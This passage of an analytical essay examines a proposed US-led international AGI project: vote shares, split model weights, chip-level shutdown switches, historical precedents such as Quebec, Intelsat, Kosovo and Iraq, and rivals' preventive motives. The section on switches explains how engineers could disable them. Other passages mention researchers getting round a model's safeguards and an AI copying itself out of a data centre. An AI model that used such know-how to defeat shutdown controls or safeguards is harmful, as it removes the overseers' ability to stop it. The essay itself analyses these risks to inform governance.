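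The same gap matters at the start, because later investors would buy their shares in stages. Before they bought any, the US would hold 52 of the 77 points held by governments, or 67.5%. If unsold shares did not count, the US could choose the company that builds the AI and set limits on the training before any later investor had a vote.

The ten points for countries in good standing may not give those countries much say either. Forethought would give seats on the governing board only to countries that had provided more than 1% of the investment, and countries in good standing would get their equity free. Half of that equity would be divided equally and half by population, so even India would have only about 0.9 points. If none of the ten points carried a vote, companies would need to buy only 12 points, rather than 22, for the US to reach two-thirds alone.

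The rule that would restrain Washington would require two-thirds of the founders to agree. Each government would have one vote regardless of its equity, so New Zealand's vote would count as much as that of the United States. Six of the nine founders would have to consent, and any four could block. The four that supply the chip industry could therefore block a decision on their own, as could the four Five Eyes countries other than the United States. But the draft treaty omits this rule and requires only a two-thirds vote by equity, even to amend the treaty itself.

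Even with the founders' rule, the US could put pressure on governments one at a time, and it would need to win over only five of the eight. It has done this kind of thing before. The economists Ilyana Kuziemko and Eric Werker found in 2006 that American aid to a developing country rose by an average of 59% while the country held a temporary seat on the UN Security Council. The founders of an AI project are richer than most aid recipients, but they depend on American trade and military protection.

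Even if the other members' shares changed, a blocking vote would only let them stop new decisions, not force anyone to act. The US could also block major decisions, including decisions to enforce the treaty, so if it broke the rules, it could vote down the penalty. The draft doesn't specify who would settle a dispute over whether a question is major, and the US would win any vote on an ordinary question.

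### What allies could lock, switch off or withhold

Forethought's physical safeguards are meant to restrain a US government that ignores the votes. Under its plan for splitting up the encrypted model weights, the US would need the consent of five partners to unlock them, and any four allies could block this by refusing. Those allies would lose the use of the model too, but they would lose fairly little if nobody had started using it.

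Allies would find it much harder to restrain the US once the model is in service. A system that answers millions of requests a day has to be unlocked in the data centres that run it, so the allies would already have consented to unlocking it. The US might also be able to do without the locked copy. Forethought expects the project to hire a company such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind, all of which are American or American-owned. The company's staff would know how they had trained the model, and the US would have plenty of chips to train another. A second training run would take time and money, but better training methods would reduce both, so the lock would probably become a weaker safeguard as the American lead grew.

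Shutdown switches could stop a model that was already running. But half of the project's data centres would be in the United States, where American engineers could look for the switches before their government broke the agreement. If a switch worked by receiving a signal, they could disable it by cutting the connection. A better design would make the chips stop unless they received new permission from the allies every few days. The chips would have to enforce that rule themselves and resist tampering by people with unlimited access to the building.

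The switches would also cover only the project's own data centres. American companies own about 70% of the world's AI computing power, and much of it would presumably stay outside the project. The treaty would forbid the companies from training very large models on that computing power, but nothing would physically stop them if the president ordered it.

Allies might also be reluctant to use a switch, because by the time a shutdown could seriously hurt the United States, their own banks, hospitals and armed forces might depend on the same AI. A government might accept damage to its own services to stop an attack or a coup, but it would be far less likely to accept it because Washington had delayed an inspection or kept a new model to itself for a few weeks. The US could therefore gain a lot through a series of small violations.

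A larger American lead would make the threat of a shutdown more powerful, because the US would lose more from one. But it would also give the US better AI for finding and disabling the switches, and more reason to try. The threat might therefore get stronger for a while and then fail completely.

Allies can use supply leverage without a switch in an American building, because the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea already control things that the US needs. Forethought says allies could also threaten to close their markets to American AI, forbid their citizens to work on American projects, or sell equipment to China instead. Selling to China would alarm the US government most, but it would also strengthen a country that many of the allies fear.

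An embargo on chipmaking machines would work slowly, because it would not affect chips already in data centres, and chip factories could keep using the machines they had. Those machines need spare parts and specialist maintenance, so withdrawing ASML's engineers would do damage sooner than refusing new orders. If the American stock of AI chips normally doubled every year, a complete cut-off of new chips for a year would leave the US with its original stock, half of what it had planned to have. That would be a serious setback in a close race with China, but it would matter much less if an intelligence explosion could run on existing chips. Forethought accepts that Dutch and Taiwanese leverage could disappear if the US built its own industry, or once it had enough chips to develop AGI.

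The US could retaliate. ASML makes important parts of the light source for its most advanced machines in San Diego, so Washington could halt Dutch production about as easily as the Dutch could halt deliveries. Taiwan makes most of the advanced chips but relies on American weapons to deter China, and American troops help defend Japan and South Korea. These countries could do the United States great harm, but each would do so only if it believed that giving way was worse than losing American protection. They have the most leverage now, while the US still needs many more chips, but a commanding American lead is not yet close enough to make them take the risk.

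### The Quebec Agreement

Britain once had a formal right to stop the United States from using the atomic bomb. On 19 August 1943 Franklin Roosevelt and Winston Churchill signed the secret *Quebec Agreement* (text at Atomic Archive), which joined the British bomb project to the American one. The two countries promised never to use the bomb against each other, and not to use it against anyone else "without each other's consent". Neither could give information about the bomb to a third country unless the other agreed. In return for paying most of the cost, the US got a veto over Britain's commercial use of atomic energy after the war. In September 1944 the two leaders agreed that full collaboration would continue after the defeat of Japan unless both countries decided to end it.

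The United States obtained British consent before it bombed Hiroshima. But Churchill's government consented without serious debate, so the episode is weak evidence of what the United States would have done if Britain had refused.

The partnership broke down soon afterwards. A US State Department paper traces a "new orientation" in atomic relations with Britain to the successful use of the bomb and Japan's surrender. Roosevelt had died in April 1945, and according to State Department records, the officials responsible had no authenticated text of his 1944 promise. On 1 August 1946 President Truman signed the Atomic Energy Act, usually called the McMahon Act, which stopped American officials from sharing atomic secrets with any foreign country, including Britain, which had helped to build the bomb. Congress had passed the act without knowing about the Quebec Agreement. When leading senators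 learned of the British veto in 1947, they insisted on ending it. Britain gave it up in January 1948 in return for a limited exchange of technical information.

An AI treaty could avoid some of these weaknesses. It would be public, and the Senate could approve it, so it would not depend on one president's memory. But Congress can override a treaty in domestic law with a later statute, and presidents can withdraw from treaties, as George W. Bush did in 2002 from one that limited missile defences. The bigger problem for shared control is that allies can lose their leverage once the technology works. Britain's scientists and uranium contacts were most useful before the bomb was built. Afterwards, the US could continue without them, and Britain had no physical way to stop it from using the weapons. Forethought's split weights and switches are meant to give allies a physical way to restrain the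 US over AI.

People who want allies to have separate capability often find more encouragement in what Britain did next. Britain built its own bomb and tested it in October 1952, hoping to win back American cooperation. A month later the US tested a true hydrogen bomb, and Britain was years behind again. The two countries did not sign a broad nuclear agreement until July 1958, after Britain had successfully tested a hydrogen bomb in November 1957. That agreement still lets them exchange materials and designs. The Soviet launch of Sputnik in October 1957 had also made Washington keener on help from allies. Building its own weapons therefore helped Britain regain access, but won it little until they were more comparable to American ones.

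Even with this access, Britain never recovered its right to refuse the use of American bombs from bases elsewhere. But in 1952 Truman and Churchill agreed that using American air bases in Britain in an emergency would be a joint decision. Allies that hosted American data centres could ask for a similar say over their use, though this would not cover data centres in the United States.

### Intelsat's votes

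The original Intelsat is a more hopeful precedent, because the United States gave up its majority of the votes and kept its word. Under the interim agreements of 1964, members voted in proportion to their expected use of the satellites, estimated from telephone traffic. According to Forethought's history, this favoured the US because long-distance domestic calls counted as well as foreign ones, so calls to Hawaii and Puerto Rico raised the American share. That share began at 60.1%, and the agreements guaranteed that it would never fall below 50.5%.

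Fourteen kinds of important decision required the American votes plus another 12.5 points. Canada, Australia and Japan had only 8.5 between them, so the US needed some European support. But if the members failed to agree within 60 days on a matter such as the budget, a contract or a launch, the requirement fell to 8.5 points, and the US could proceed with the support of those three alone. For most of the important decisions, the US initially needed about 31% of the votes held by other members, almost exactly the share it would need in the AGI plan. In practice, the members took most decisions unanimously.

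The interim agreements also required a permanent settlement that all members would help to negotiate. Talks began in 1969, and the new terms took effect in 1973. They capped the US at 40% of the votes, however much it used the system. Management passed gradually from Comsat, the American company that had run Intelsat, to the organisation itself. Members also got a procedure for setting up separate regional systems, which the US had wanted to keep banned.

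American negotiators had expected to lose influence and tried to make the interim period last as long as possible. They cared most about the type of satellite, and they had won that choice early on. Everyone expected other countries to catch up technologically, so the US was giving up control it would have struggled to keep anyway.

The US armed forces had less to lose with Intelsat than they would with AGI, because they built separate, classified satellite systems. American export rules also made it difficult for Intelsat to get technical information about those systems. When the United States gave up its majority in Intelsat, it lost the ability to dictate how other countries made telephone calls.

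The timing would also be worse for the allies. Talks on permanent terms for the AGI project might not start until after an intelligence explosion had made the American lead enormous. The allies would then be asking the United States for votes when it might no longer need their chips, money or scientists.

### The order of 12 June 2026

The US government has already shown how quickly it can cut allies off from frontier AI. On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released two versions of the same model. Fable 5 was for the public and had strong safeguards, while Mythos 5 had fewer and was available only to a small group of trusted organisations, to find and repair weaknesses in their software. Three days later the government ordered the company to suspend access for all foreign nationals, wherever they were. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) records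 that the order covered the company's own foreign employees and gave no details of the security concern. The company could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone.

Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) called the order unprecedented. It came ten days after Trump signed an executive order on AI that, according to Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026), explicitly ruled out mandatory government licences. Critics thought the new export controls amounted to a licensing system. Allies therefore have reason to be cautious about relying on an American president's written assurance.

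Close partners got no special treatment. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, had helped check Fable 5's safeguards before its release. *Trump rejects UK plea for Anthropic AI ban exemption* (Stan, 2026) reports that the British government spent the following weekend lobbying for an exemption from the ban, and that a source close to Trump told The Telegraph there was "zero chance" of one. The EU secured an offer of access to Mythos after weeks of negotiation and lost it within days, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). Canada's cyber security centre had gained access little more than a week before the ban.

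The ban was probably not aimed at the allies. City AM's *Trump to reject UK plea over Anthropic ban* relayed reports that officials had wanted to make Anthropic withdraw the models entirely while they assessed the danger. This is only partly reassuring, because it means Washington could disrupt allied governments' cyber defences without any quarrel with them.

On 26 June the government let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again, but no foreign ones. Four days later it lifted the controls on both models. The concern had started when Amazon researchers got round Fable 5's safeguards and made it identify software flaws. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that weaker models, including a Chinese one, could find the same flaws. The company still trained a new filter that blocked the technique in more than 99% of cases, and promised the US government earlier access to future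 models and more help with testing them.

These concessions went to Washington. *US lifts curbs on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models* (The Express Tribune, 2026) reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, in a letter seen by Reuters, kept the right to bring back a licence requirement if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments. When the controls ended, Anthropic was still negotiating over foreign users' access to Mythos 5. *Canadians can once again access Anthropic’s Fable after US lifts ban* (Riehl, 2026) notes that on 2 July it was unclear whether Canadian organisations had regained access to the model.

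It is hard to tell how much allied complaints contributed to the reversal. The order did hurt the US by giving foreign customers a reason not to build on American AI, as Axios pointed out. British ministers responded by calling for more AI capability at home. Cybersecurity experts, including staff at Nvidia and Mercedes-Benz, warned in an open letter that the ban could make Western networks less secure. This kind of pressure can make a government reconsider, but it did not prevent the order or get any ally an exemption.

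Supporters of a US free hand can instead point out that the government acted as soon as it believed it had found a dangerous flaw, which it could not have done if it had needed the consent of six founders. If the flaw had been as serious as officials feared, a few weeks without the model would have done little harm by comparison. The US also broke no treaty, because the allies had no right to the model. The episode is therefore better evidence of what happens to allies without formal rights than of whether Washington would honour such rights.

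It also shows a weakness in shared control that a vote would not fix. The same kind of order could lock a joint project's foreign scientists out of an American laboratory in one afternoon. Allied governments would then have no experts of their own inside to tell them what was happening when they had to decide whether to use their switches.

Leicht's proposed deals for guaranteed access would have had problems too. For the first two weeks, nobody had the models, so an American company could have told an ally that it was treating everyone equally. From 26 June, it could have kept its promise only by breaking American law.

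The allies' ability to see what American developers are doing has since become less certain. In September Anthropic reportedly left the British institute out of pre-release testing of Mythos 5.1, the first time it had done so for one of its models (Kelly, 2026, *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*). Allies can hardly object to a dangerous model, by voting or otherwise, if they do not know what it can do. A treaty would have to give them a right to inspect models, so that their access did not depend on a company's goodwill.

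### Why a leader might bind itself

If allies cannot force the United States to accept limits, they have to hope that it will choose to. *After Victory*, a 2001 book by the political scientist G. John Ikenberry, explains why a dominant country might do so. It compares the settlements that followed the major wars that ended in 1815, 1918 and 1945.

A country that has just won a major war can dominate the others, abandon them or build institutions that also limit its own power. Ikenberry thought the third choice could benefit the winner most. The winner knows that its advantage will fade, and rules made while it is strongest may continue to serve it afterwards. Ruling by threats also takes a lot of resources. Weaker countries fear that the leader will bully or desert them, and if it accepts limits on doing either, they have less reason to resist it or join forces against it.

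The leader also has to make its promise believable, which Ikenberry thought was easier for a democracy. Its debates are public, so foreign governments can see a change of policy coming, and they can lobby its legislature and officials to influence it. He used this to explain why the United States tied itself to NATO and the postwar economic institutions, and why its allies mostly accepted American leadership instead of balancing against it. Intelsat fits the theory well, because the US gave up future votes in return for early influence and willing partners.

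Realists, who think power and security largely determine how states behave, doubt that allies could restrain the United States. John Mearsheimer argued in a 1994 essay, *The False Promise of International Institutions*, that institutions mostly reflect the distribution of power and have little independent effect on what states do. On this view, the US cooperated with its allies during the Cold War because it needed them against the Soviet Union, and it could ignore or disable an institution that got in its way. In 2003 it invaded Iraq despite French and German opposition and without the Security Council's explicit approval. From 2017 it blocked the appointment of judges to the World Trade Organization's appeals body, which stopped hearing cases in 2019 for lack of members.

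A follower of Ikenberry can answer that institutions were only meant to attach consequences to disobedience, and that the US did lose support and partners by invading Iraq. This is a reasonable defence of NATO or the WTO. It is weaker if the US is deciding whether to seize control of a superintelligent AI, because the gains could outweigh any diplomatic losses. Allies would then need binding constraints, and the restraint Ikenberry describes may not be binding enough.

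His reasons also weaken as an AI lead grows. A leader that expects to get stronger every year has no need to protect itself against decline. If AI can do most of the work of soldiers, engineers and officials, the leader will depend less on willing partners, and threats may become easier to carry out. The June order also casts some doubt on how open American policy is, since friendly governments had no warning and their lobbying failed.

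American leaders might also accept limits because they fear one another. A president who expected the other party to win the next election might want allies to have some control over American AI. The political scientist Andrew Moravcsik found a similar motive in the negotiations that produced the European Convention on Human Rights in 1950. New democracies, worried about a return to dictatorship, were the most eager for binding enforcement, while long-established ones such as Britain resisted it. Americans may be too confident in their constitution to want this kind of insurance, though a serious political crisis could change their minds.

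All these motives are strongest while Washington is unsure whether its lead will last and who will control it. A president with those doubts might accept switches under foreign control and a founders' veto in exchange for secure supplies of chips. A president who already had superintelligence would have little reason to agree, so allies would need to have these controls installed and tested before then.

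## Whether more decision-makers decide better

Even if the allies had installed reliable controls in time, they would still have to use them well. Extra governments might catch an American mistake, but they might also block or delay good decisions. To consider this separately from the danger of abuse, suppose all the governments want the same safe outcome and disagree only because some misjudge the facts.

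### Nine governments and one risky system

Forethought's plan would ask nine founding governments whether to deploy a new AI system. Assume that each government judges the system independently and is wrong one time in five, whether the system is good or bad. The results depend on how many of them have to agree:

| Who must approve | Bad systems approved | Good systems refused |
|---|---|---|
| A single government | 20% | 20% |
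| Any one of nine | 87% | Almost none |
| Five of nine | 2% | 2% |
| Six of nine | 0.3% | 9% |
| The US and any five of the other eight | 0.2% | 25% |
| All nine | Almost none | 87% |

Under the six-of-nine rule, a bad system gets through only if at least six governments wrongly approve it. A good system is blocked if at least four wrongly object, which is more likely. If all nine must agree, one mistaken objection blocks a good system, and the chance of at least one is 87% (1 − 0.8⁹).

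The French mathematician Condorcet showed in 1785 that a larger group voting by majority is more reliable if each voter is right more often than wrong and their mistakes are independent. If each voter is usually wrong, a larger group does worse.

Forethought's plan is stricter than a plain six-of-nine rule, because the US would also have enough votes to block any major decision. With that veto, the project would approve about as many bad systems as without it, but would refuse nearly three times as many good ones, more than the US would refuse if it decided alone.

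The best rule depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. If good and bad systems come up equally often, requiring all nine to agree is better than requiring six only if approving a bad system does more than about 250 times as much harm as refusing a good one. For most software the ratio is far lower, but for a system that might escape human control it could be higher.

The one-in-five figure is invented, and governments would not all judge equally well. The US has most of the leading developers and might understand their systems better than New Zealand does. Suppose the US were wrong 10% of the time and the other eight governments 40%. Compared with the US deciding alone, requiring six of nine votes for approval would still reduce the share of bad systems approved from 10% to about 6%, but it would raise the share of good systems refused from 10% to 43%. The case for letting the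 US decide alone is therefore stronger if allied officials are much less competent than American ones, and if refusing a good system does a lot of harm.

### Why separate projects can be worse than one

If nine governments each owned frontier AI, any of them could deploy a dangerous system without asking the others. In this example, at least one would do so 87% of the time. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) explains why this happens even when everyone means well.

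In their model, several actors each estimate the value of an initiative that would affect them all. Each estimate is the true value plus a random error, and each actor goes ahead if its own estimate is positive. Suppose the true value is −1 and the errors have a standard deviation of 1. A single actor then has about a 16% chance of wrongly going ahead. The chance that at least one actor does so is about 50% with four actors and 79% with nine. A majority vote follows the middle estimate, which tends to be close to the truth. But when any actor can go ahead alone, the most optimistic one decides, and its estimate is likely to be further above the truth the more actors there are.

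Bostrom and colleagues give the hydrogen bomb as an example. In the late 1970s perhaps four governments knew how it worked, and all had kept it secret. Staff at the American magazine *The Progressive* worked out the mechanism and published it because they thought nuclear secrecy did more harm than good. A single AI project that released its model weights could likewise undo the caution of all the others.

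A US-led advantage can have the same problem. If five American companies each decided for itself whether to release a dangerous system, and each was wrong 20% of the time, at least one would release it 67% of the time. A government that had to approve every release would bring this down to 20%.

One remedy is for each actor to require a larger expected benefit before acting. In a simple version of the model, each of two actors should go ahead only if it estimates the benefit at above 0.54, and each of four only if it estimates it at above 1. Another remedy is for everyone able to act to vote and follow the majority. A third is to let one member decide, even one chosen arbitrarily, such as the tallest. That would remove the bias that comes from having many possible actors, which is an argument for letting Washington decide alone. But Bostrom and colleagues point out that this would leave the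 group unprotected from that member's own mistakes.

Vetoes produce the opposite bias, because the most pessimistic member decides. An alliance that gave every member a veto to escape the unilateralist's curse would refuse good systems as often as separate projects would release bad ones, which is why 87% appears twice in the table.

*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, a forum essay replying to Bostrom and colleagues' paper, defends people who act without general consent. One case that supports this view is Daniel Ellsberg's leak of the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, which most of his colleagues with access presumably would not have leaked. Bostrom and colleagues take the objection seriously, but answer that successful mavericks may be easier to remember than harmful ones, and that past societies may have been so deferential that some extra recklessness did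 them good.

The objection is strongest where people can reverse a mistake or avoid it. If one country puts an unreliable AI system in its tax office, the others can see the results and choose not to copy it. Separate projects also make it very unlikely that everyone will miss a useful system. The objection is much weaker for published model weights, because nobody can take them back.

### Nine governments reading the same file

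The example so far assumes that the nine governments make their mistakes independently. If they all relied on the same American test results, a flaw in the tests would mislead all nine at once. The six-of-nine rule would then approve 20% of bad systems, no fewer than a single government would.

A partial overlap does nearly as much damage. Suppose each government is still wrong 20% of the time, but half of those errors come from shared evidence that misleads everyone. At least six of the nine would then approve about 10% of bad systems, more than 30 times as many as if they judged independently. Adding more governments would not bring that share below 10%, because the same evidence would mislead them too. Shared mistakes also weaken the unilateralist's curse. If all nine governments always made the same mistakes, nine separate projects would release a bad system only 20% of the time.

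Officials who read the same evidence can miss the same gap in it, so allies would need their own testers with direct access to the model. American companies currently control that access, and Anthropic reportedly excluded Britain's testers in September.

How the governments confer also matters. In a 2011 experiment, Jan Lorenz and colleagues asked 144 students factual questions and let some of them see other people's answers before answering again. Those students' estimates moved closer together without becoming more accurate as a group, and the students became more confident. Governments could reduce this problem by testing a system separately and recording their verdicts before discussing it.

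Using AI for the assessment could make governments' judgments less independent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg et al., 2025) found that, on one set of test questions, when two models both answered wrongly, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Nine governments that asked similar American models to check a system might believe they had nine independent opinions when they had little more than one.

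### The cost of waiting

Even a group that reaches the right answer may reach it too late. If the length of tasks AI can handle keeps doubling every 3.6 months, the rate METR found, those tasks will be about 1.8 times as long after a three-month wait and about 9% longer after two weeks. A project that stops while governments deliberate gives rivals that much time to catch up. If the project continues, the governments may approve a system that its developers have already replaced.

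As with Aschenbrenner's six-month pause, how harmful the delay is depends on the size of the lead. A short delay is worthwhile if officials use it for better tests rather than just waiting for a minister to respond.

### Kosovo, 1999

NATO's air war against Yugoslavia is an example of allied governments sharing urgent decisions. In March 1999 the alliance, which then had 19 members, began bombing to make President Slobodan Milosevic stop his forces' violence against ethnic Albanians in Kosovo. It expected to need about two days of strikes, but the war lasted 78 days.

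*NATO's Air War for Kosovo*, a RAND study for the US Air Force (Lambeth 2001), found that only three of the 19 governments, the United States, Britain and France, reviewed individual targets, while the others voted on broad categories. *Bombing by Committee* (Priest 1999) reports that the leaders of the three countries agreed in advance which strikes each of them could veto. The French president, Jacques Chirac, could veto strikes in Montenegro, and Tony Blair could veto those by B-52 bombers flying from British bases. All three leaders could review strikes likely to kill or affect many civilians.

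*Kosovo Air Operations* (2001), a report by the US Congress's audit office, the GAO, found that these reviews often added two weeks to the approval of a target. Of 778 fixed targets that the commanding general had approved, 495 needed permission from someone more senior, and more than 150 were still waiting when the war ended. Planners wanted to stop production at an oil refinery, for example, but received permission to strike only some of the targets there, so the refinery was never completely disabled. The allies were only partly responsible for the delays, because many targets also went to American political leaders for review.

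France objected most often, but Priest found that it permanently refused only one target, a bridge in Belgrade where Serbian volunteers were acting as human shields. Its objections had more effect on the timing and form of other attacks. The Americans wanted to hit the electricity system in the first week. After France rejected strikes that would have cut the power for days or weeks, the Americans offered a secret weapon that short-circuited power lines with carbon thread. NATO used it in early May, cutting power to 70% of the country, but most of the power was back within a day. Three weeks later France accepted heavier attacks that also disrupted water supplies.

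Allied reviews therefore made the first attack milder, but they did not prevent the most disputed attacks. France hesitated over bombing Serbian television because journalists might die, and then agreed. Human Rights Watch later judged nine attacks illegitimate, including the one on the broadcaster's headquarters, and counted about 500 civilian deaths during the war. Nobody knows how many more civilians would have died without the reviews.

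Some senior American officials told GAO that the Kosovo war lasted two or three times as long as it would have without NATO's restrictions. Michael Short, the American general in charge of the air campaign, also blamed the allies. He told the Senate he would have bombed Belgrade's power supply, the Danube bridges and several headquarters on the first night (CBS News, *U.S. General Raps France*). Tully (1999) reports that Short thought Washington should have put political pressure on France. The Los Angeles Times' *NATO's Slow Fuse* pointed out that Serbian forces continued to drive Albanians from their homes while NATO debated the limits on bombing.

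These estimates come mainly from American commanders, who had reason to blame the restrictions for their difficulties. Short's plan also had American opponents, so removing the French veto would not have settled the argument over it. Lambeth describes a long dispute between Short and Wesley Clark, the American general who commanded NATO's forces. Clark wanted to attack Serbian troops in Kosovo, which Short thought wasted bombs, and Clark's view prevailed for most of the war.

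NATO's leaders shared the most serious misjudgement. They expected Milosevic to give in after a few days of bombing because he had made peace in Bosnia after NATO air strikes in 1995. Lambeth thinks they misread that episode. The Serbs had also been losing on the ground in 1995, and Milosevic cared far more about Kosovo than about Bosnia. American government reports in early 1999 predicted that he would quickly seek peace, and the alliance's 19 governments did not correct the mistake.

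A better forecast might have prevented the war. Some senior American officials doubted that NATO would have started bombing if certain allies had known it would take almost three months. For people who think the war was justified, this shows the danger of requiring every ally's consent, since one nervous ally could have blocked it.

American secrecy also limited what the allies could check. On 7 May American B-2 bombers hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, killing three people. The CIA had picked the wrong building, and US databases still listed the embassy at its old address. According to Lambeth, the Pentagon kept the details of B-2 missions from its allies. The allies might have missed the error too, but a government with its own map of Belgrade would have had a chance to notice it.

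Cohen and Shelton (2000), the US defence secretary and the country's most senior military officer, credited the victory in Kosovo to a cohesive alliance. They had an interest in saying so, but the US did need allied bases and airspace, so an American war free of allied interference is not an entirely realistic comparison. An AI project that needed allied chips or data centres would be in a similar position.

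### Iraq, 2003

US allies could delay American decisions during the Kosovo war, but they could only object to the invasion of Iraq. Some of them accepted the same faulty evidence about Iraq's weapons as the US government did.

The American claim that Iraq had mobile biological weapons laboratories rested largely on one Iraqi defector in Germany, codenamed Curveball. German intelligence passed his reports to the Americans, and Colin Powell, the US secretary of state, used them in his speech to the UN Security Council in February 2003. German officials had warned the CIA that they could not verify his story, which turned out to be false, but the warning never reached Powell. Several governments appeared to be confirming one another when they were partly repeating the same man's claims.

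A British inquiry led by John Chilcot reported in 2016 that Tony Blair's government had based its policy on flawed intelligence that nobody had properly challenged, and had presented the threat from Iraq with unjustified certainty. The inquiry found that Iraq posed no imminent threat in March 2003, that containment could have continued for some time, and that most of the Security Council wanted UN inspections to go on. A few more months of inspections would have cost little compared with the war and might have shown that Iraq had no weapons of mass destruction.

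Chilcot also concluded that Blair overestimated his influence over American decisions. Blair had helped persuade President George W. Bush to go to the United Nations in 2002, which brought the inspectors back to Iraq, but he could not get them more time. When Turkey's parliament refused to let American troops invade from Turkish territory, the United States attacked from the south instead, so allied dissent changed the route of the invasion without stopping it.

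France and Germany were right to want more inspections in Iraq, though they too suspected that it had banned weapons. They disagreed with Washington mainly over whether the danger justified a war. So a second government that weighs the same risks differently can improve a decision even without better information.

A binding vote might not have stopped the invasion either. Of the nine countries in Forethought's plan, the United States, Britain and Australia sent troops to invade, while Japan, South Korea and the Netherlands gave political support. Canada, Germany and New Zealand did not support it. Six of the nine therefore supported the invasion, exactly the number of founders the plan requires for a major decision. Some of the supporters might have been more careful if their votes had been decisive. But Japan and South Korea relied on American protection, which would still have influenced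 them in a formal vote.

An official Dutch inquiry led by Willibrord Davids found in 2010 that the country's intelligence services had been more cautious than ministers about Iraq's weapons, and that ministries had picked out the statements that supported the position they had already taken. Independent testers would likewise be of little use to an AI project if their governments had already decided to follow Washington.

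Statistical studies of war give some support to the idea that leaders choose better when they need consent. In *Democracies at War* (2002), the political scientists Dan Reiter and Allan Stam found that democracies had won 93% of the wars they had started since 1816. They argued that leaders who answer to voters pick their wars more carefully. Ajin Choi replied in 2003 that democracies also win because they are reliable partners for one another. But a country can win a war that it was foolish to start. The invasion of Iraq counts as a success by this measure because American-led forces took Baghdad in about three weeks.

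### Which decisions can wait

Allied consent is most useful for decisions that are hard to reverse and can safely take weeks. These include choosing the company that will build the AI, deciding what its developers may train it to do, and publishing model weights. Publication probably justifies the strictest rule, because governments can reverse a mistaken refusal but cannot recall published weights.

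In an emergency, waiting for a vote could do more damage than a wrong decision. If an AI system were copying itself out of a data centre, or a hostile state were using stolen model weights to attack a power grid, one official would need authority to respond within minutes. During the Kosovo war, American planes were already on their way to bomb a Belgrade television tower when the Pentagon learned that journalists were inside. Joseph Ralston, the acting head of the US armed forces, ordered the planes to turn back without first consulting NATO's 19 governments.

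Governments can prepare for such cases by agreeing beforehand what one person may decide. NATO eventually let its commanding general approve strikes on mobile targets, and on fixed targets where planners expected fewer than 20 civilian casualties, while political leaders kept control of the more sensitive strikes. It would have saved time by doing this before the war. Forethought's draft treaty has no comparable exception. It lists deploying a model among the major decisions, even if the model would defend against an attack already under way.

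It also matters what happens when governments cannot agree. Suppose each of the nine founders independently misjudges whether a training run is dangerous 20% of the time. A dangerous run then goes ahead 0.3% of the time if six votes are needed to continue it, but about 9% of the time if six are needed to stop it. Requiring six votes to continue also stops about 9% of harmless runs, which is a small drawback if each stop lasts a few days and a serious one if a rival is close behind.

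The project could combine speed with caution by letting its director pause a run at once but requiring six governments to agree before it restarts. This works well when the West has a comfortable lead. It helps much less if China is weeks away from a similar system and American commanders want to deploy an untested one for defence. Officials would then have good reason both to hurry and to wait, and adding governments would not give them more time.

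## How rivals would react

A rival that is only weeks behind may speed up its own work, but if it expects to fall behind for good, it also has a reason to attack while it still can. Political scientists call this the preventive motive. It can lead to war even if the leader has no hostile plans, because the rival only has to doubt that the leader's good intentions will last.

### When it makes sense to strike first

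A rival would most fear that the United States would use a decisive lead to threaten its survival, which *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) calls "trampling." Suppose China sees a 50% chance that an American project will produce such a lead, a 50% chance that the US would then trample it, and a 50% chance that an attack would stop the project. Attacking would cut the risk of being trampled from 25% to 12.5%. China would have to weigh that reduction against the consequences of an attack, which could include nuclear war.

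Those figures are invented, but Patell and Guest think real governments would be unsure about the first two. A rival might also expect the American lead to be temporary. If so, a little reassurance could prevent an attack.

The leader in AI, and not only its rivals, could start a war. In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash consider whether a state might go to war to secure the advantages of AGI for itself, as well as to deny them to others.

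The early nuclear age is the closest precedent. From 1945 to 1949, only the United States had atomic bombs. The Soviet Union spied on the American project and built its own bomb as fast as it could, but it did not attack the United States. In 1963, as China approached its first nuclear test, American officials discussed bombing the Chinese facilities, and President Kennedy's envoy sounded out the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, about joint action. Khrushchev showed no interest, and China tested a bomb in October 1964. States have been readier to attack countries that had no nuclear weapons. Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981, and Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025.

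This record suggests that China would rather spy and race than start a war. But a decisive Western lead in AI would threaten China more than a few dozen early American atomic bombs threatened the Soviet Union. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine either superpower attacking the other over seemingly harmless computing, especially while officials think of superintelligence as science fiction. They think an attack would be more likely if one side's AI were visibly in an intelligence explosion. They also worry that a race would make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to end in war.

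Katzke and Futerman think a rival government might launch a limited attack on data centres or chip factories, using conventional missiles or malware, in the hope that the United States would not respond with nuclear weapons. In one war game they cite, the players who were behind in AI regularly ended up in direct military conflict. This is weak evidence of what real leaders would do, because the players did not face the consequences of a real war.

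### Mutual assured AI malfunction

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes using rivals' urge to attack as a deterrent. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang then headed the data company Scale AI. Under their proposal, called "mutual assured AI malfunction", or MAIM, any state that makes an aggressive bid for dominance through AI can expect its rivals to sabotage the project, and this expectation would deter states from trying.

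The name echoes mutual assured destruction, the nuclear stand-off of the Cold War, but the two work differently. Nuclear deterrence depends on retaliation. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) gives a formula for the smallest prize that would justify a nuclear first strike:

(I + (1 − π)D) / π

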